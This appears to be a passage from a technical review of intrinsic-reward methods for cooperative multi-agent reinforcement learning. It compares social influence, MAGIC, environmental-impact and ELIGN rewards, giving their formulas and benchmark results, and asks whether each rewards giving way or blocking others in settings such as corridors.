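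In one Cleanup group, the influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their own view. Standing still therefore helped the group as a signal, but a bonus for cleaning would not have rewarded it. The same habit would be less helpful in a corridor, where an agent standing still can block others.

### Blocking someone is also influence

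Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others without cooperating, and that the result may depend on the task and on the weight of the influence reward. Their most direct evidence that influence can be helpful comes from a small game in which one agent is trapped in a box. The other can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of episodes. Because the special action in this game was a helpful one, the test shows that influence can motivate help, but not that an agent would choose help over an equally influential way of doing harm.

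Their better reply concerns messages. A listener can ignore a message, and it learns how to act only from its own environment reward, so it should respond only if doing so helps. In support, Jaques and colleagues found that agents more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that the argument may fail if agents meet only once, because a liar then has no influence to lose.

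This reply doesn't apply to physical influence, because an agent can ignore a useless message but not another agent standing in its way. The version that uses predicted actions may encourage crowding, since it counts influence only on agents within view. Jaques and colleagues accept this and compare it to people's wish for company.

More recent methods address the objection by taking rewards into account again. *PIMAEX* (2025) includes a term that multiplies an agent's influence on another by the other's reward, so the agent shares in the consequences. *CARGO*, the driving method, combines influence with the benefit to the team.

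Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, start from an example that is close to the corridor. Two predators are chasing a prey, and one of them gives way. This doesn't bring it any nearer to the prey, but it helps its partner reach a better position several steps later. In their other example, a predator changes its partner's route just as strongly but only gets in the way. Their intrinsic reward for agent *i* is

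$$r_i = \lambda\,\kappa\,c_i$$

where λ sets its strength. To compute $c_i$, a learned model simulates the next few steps with the agent's real action and then with alternatives, and measures how much its teammates' futures differ. The gate κ lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the latest step has improved the team's prospects. In the first example the gate should be fairly open, and in the second nearly closed.

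Average performance rose by 26.9 percent over the leading earlier methods in a set of simple movement games and by 10.1 percent in StarCraft battles. But the gate works only if all agents share one task reward, so it can't be used to evaluate a concession between agents with separate goals. The whole team also shares a single value of κ at each step, so if one agent gives way while another blocks a third, the same value applies to both.

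### The world with and without an agent

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how different an agent's surroundings would be if another agent were absent. Each agent trains a network to predict the main features of its own next view from everyone's actions, then repeats the prediction with one agent's action left out. The difference between the two predictions, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the omitted agent's environmental impact.

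The impact isn't a reward in itself. It changes the comparison in inequity aversion, so agents still need to see one another's rewards. In the version that penalises being ahead, agent *k* loses

$$\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\max(e_k - d_{kj}\,e_j,\;0)$$

This is the usual penalty, except that it multiplies the other agent's running total $e_j$ by $d_{kj}$, that agent's impact as judged by agent *k*. Suppose two agents both have a total of 6 and β is 0.05. If the other agent has an impact of 1, perhaps because it has just cleaned the river, there is no penalty. If its impact is 0.25, its total counts as only 1.5, and agent *k* loses about 0.23 points per step. The penalty is meant to make an agent responsible for doing more when others have contributed little.

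The groups' average total rewards were:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | 484 | 622 |
| Inequity aversion | 432 | 495 |
| Social influence | 554 | 476 |
| Environmental impact | 663 | 686 |

Environmental impact came first in both games. In Harvest, its lead over agents with no intrinsic reward was only 10 percent over five runs, and it disappeared when all the methods used PPO. In the same table, social influence lowered the total reward in Harvest, whereas all three versions of it had raised the total for Jaques and colleagues. They had used five agents in Harvest instead of four and had searched for the best settings for each method. The benefit of social influence probably depends on such details.

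Like influence, environmental impact measures the size of a change, not whether anyone benefits. The blocking test for warehouse robots also removes an agent and recalculates, but it then checks whether another agent's path gets shorter, which shows whether the removed agent was in the way. Environmental impact might also miss a parked robot. The calculation leaves out the agent's latest action but starts from a view in which the agent is already present, so an agent that has been blocking a corridor for a while may seem to have little impact.

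### Doing what the neighbours expect

Influence rewards favour actions that change what others do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, reward almost the opposite, being predictable. The name is short for "expectation alignment", and the inspiration is the way animals in a swarm coordinate by anticipating those nearby. The intrinsic reward is

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\big\|\,o_i' - f_j(o_i, a_i)\,\big\|$$

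Here $o_i'$ is what agent *i* sees after its action, $f_j$ is agent *j*'s prediction of that, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the agents nearby, including *i* itself. The reward is higher when the predictions are more accurate. In practice, an agent can't access its neighbours' models, so it uses its own model and the part of its view that the neighbour can also see.

Ma and colleagues explain the idea with two agents and a goal. If everyone expects the nearer agent to take the goal, and it does, the other can look for a different one. The formula doesn't quite measure this. The prediction already takes agent *i*'s action $a_i$ as an input, so the reward depends on how predictable the action's result was, not on whether anyone expected the action.

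The main test was cooperative navigation, in which agents have to spread out over an equal number of goals. The agents already shared a team reward for the goals they occupied, so they had no conflict of interest. They only had to work out who should go where. The table combines results from the paper and its supplement, where Ma and colleagues report the tests with equal distances and a central critic. One version of the reward uses only the agent's own predictions, and the other includes its neighbours':

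| Cooperative navigation | No intrinsic reward | Own predictions | Neighbours' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 139 | 156 | 141 |
| 5 agents | 460 | 498 | 489 |
| 3 agents, all equally far from every goal | 97 | 110 | 92 |
| 3 agents, trained with a central critic | 113 | 137 | 119 |

Both versions usually helped, but the one based on neighbours' expectations was weaker in every row. With three agents, it scored only 2 points more than no intrinsic reward. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With five agents, a reward for finding surprising situations, which is nearly the reverse of ELIGN, reached 497.

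The test with equal distances most resembles two agents at a doorway, because nothing in the layout determines who should go where. Ma and colleagues observed that agents with the intrinsic reward went for different goals, while agents without it went for the same one. The average number of goals occupied at any moment rose only from 0.26 to 0.29 out of three, so the agents were still far from solving the problem.

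Predictable movements are easier to plan around, so predictability could help in a corridor. But it doesn't ensure that an agent gives way, since a robot parked in the middle is also very predictable.
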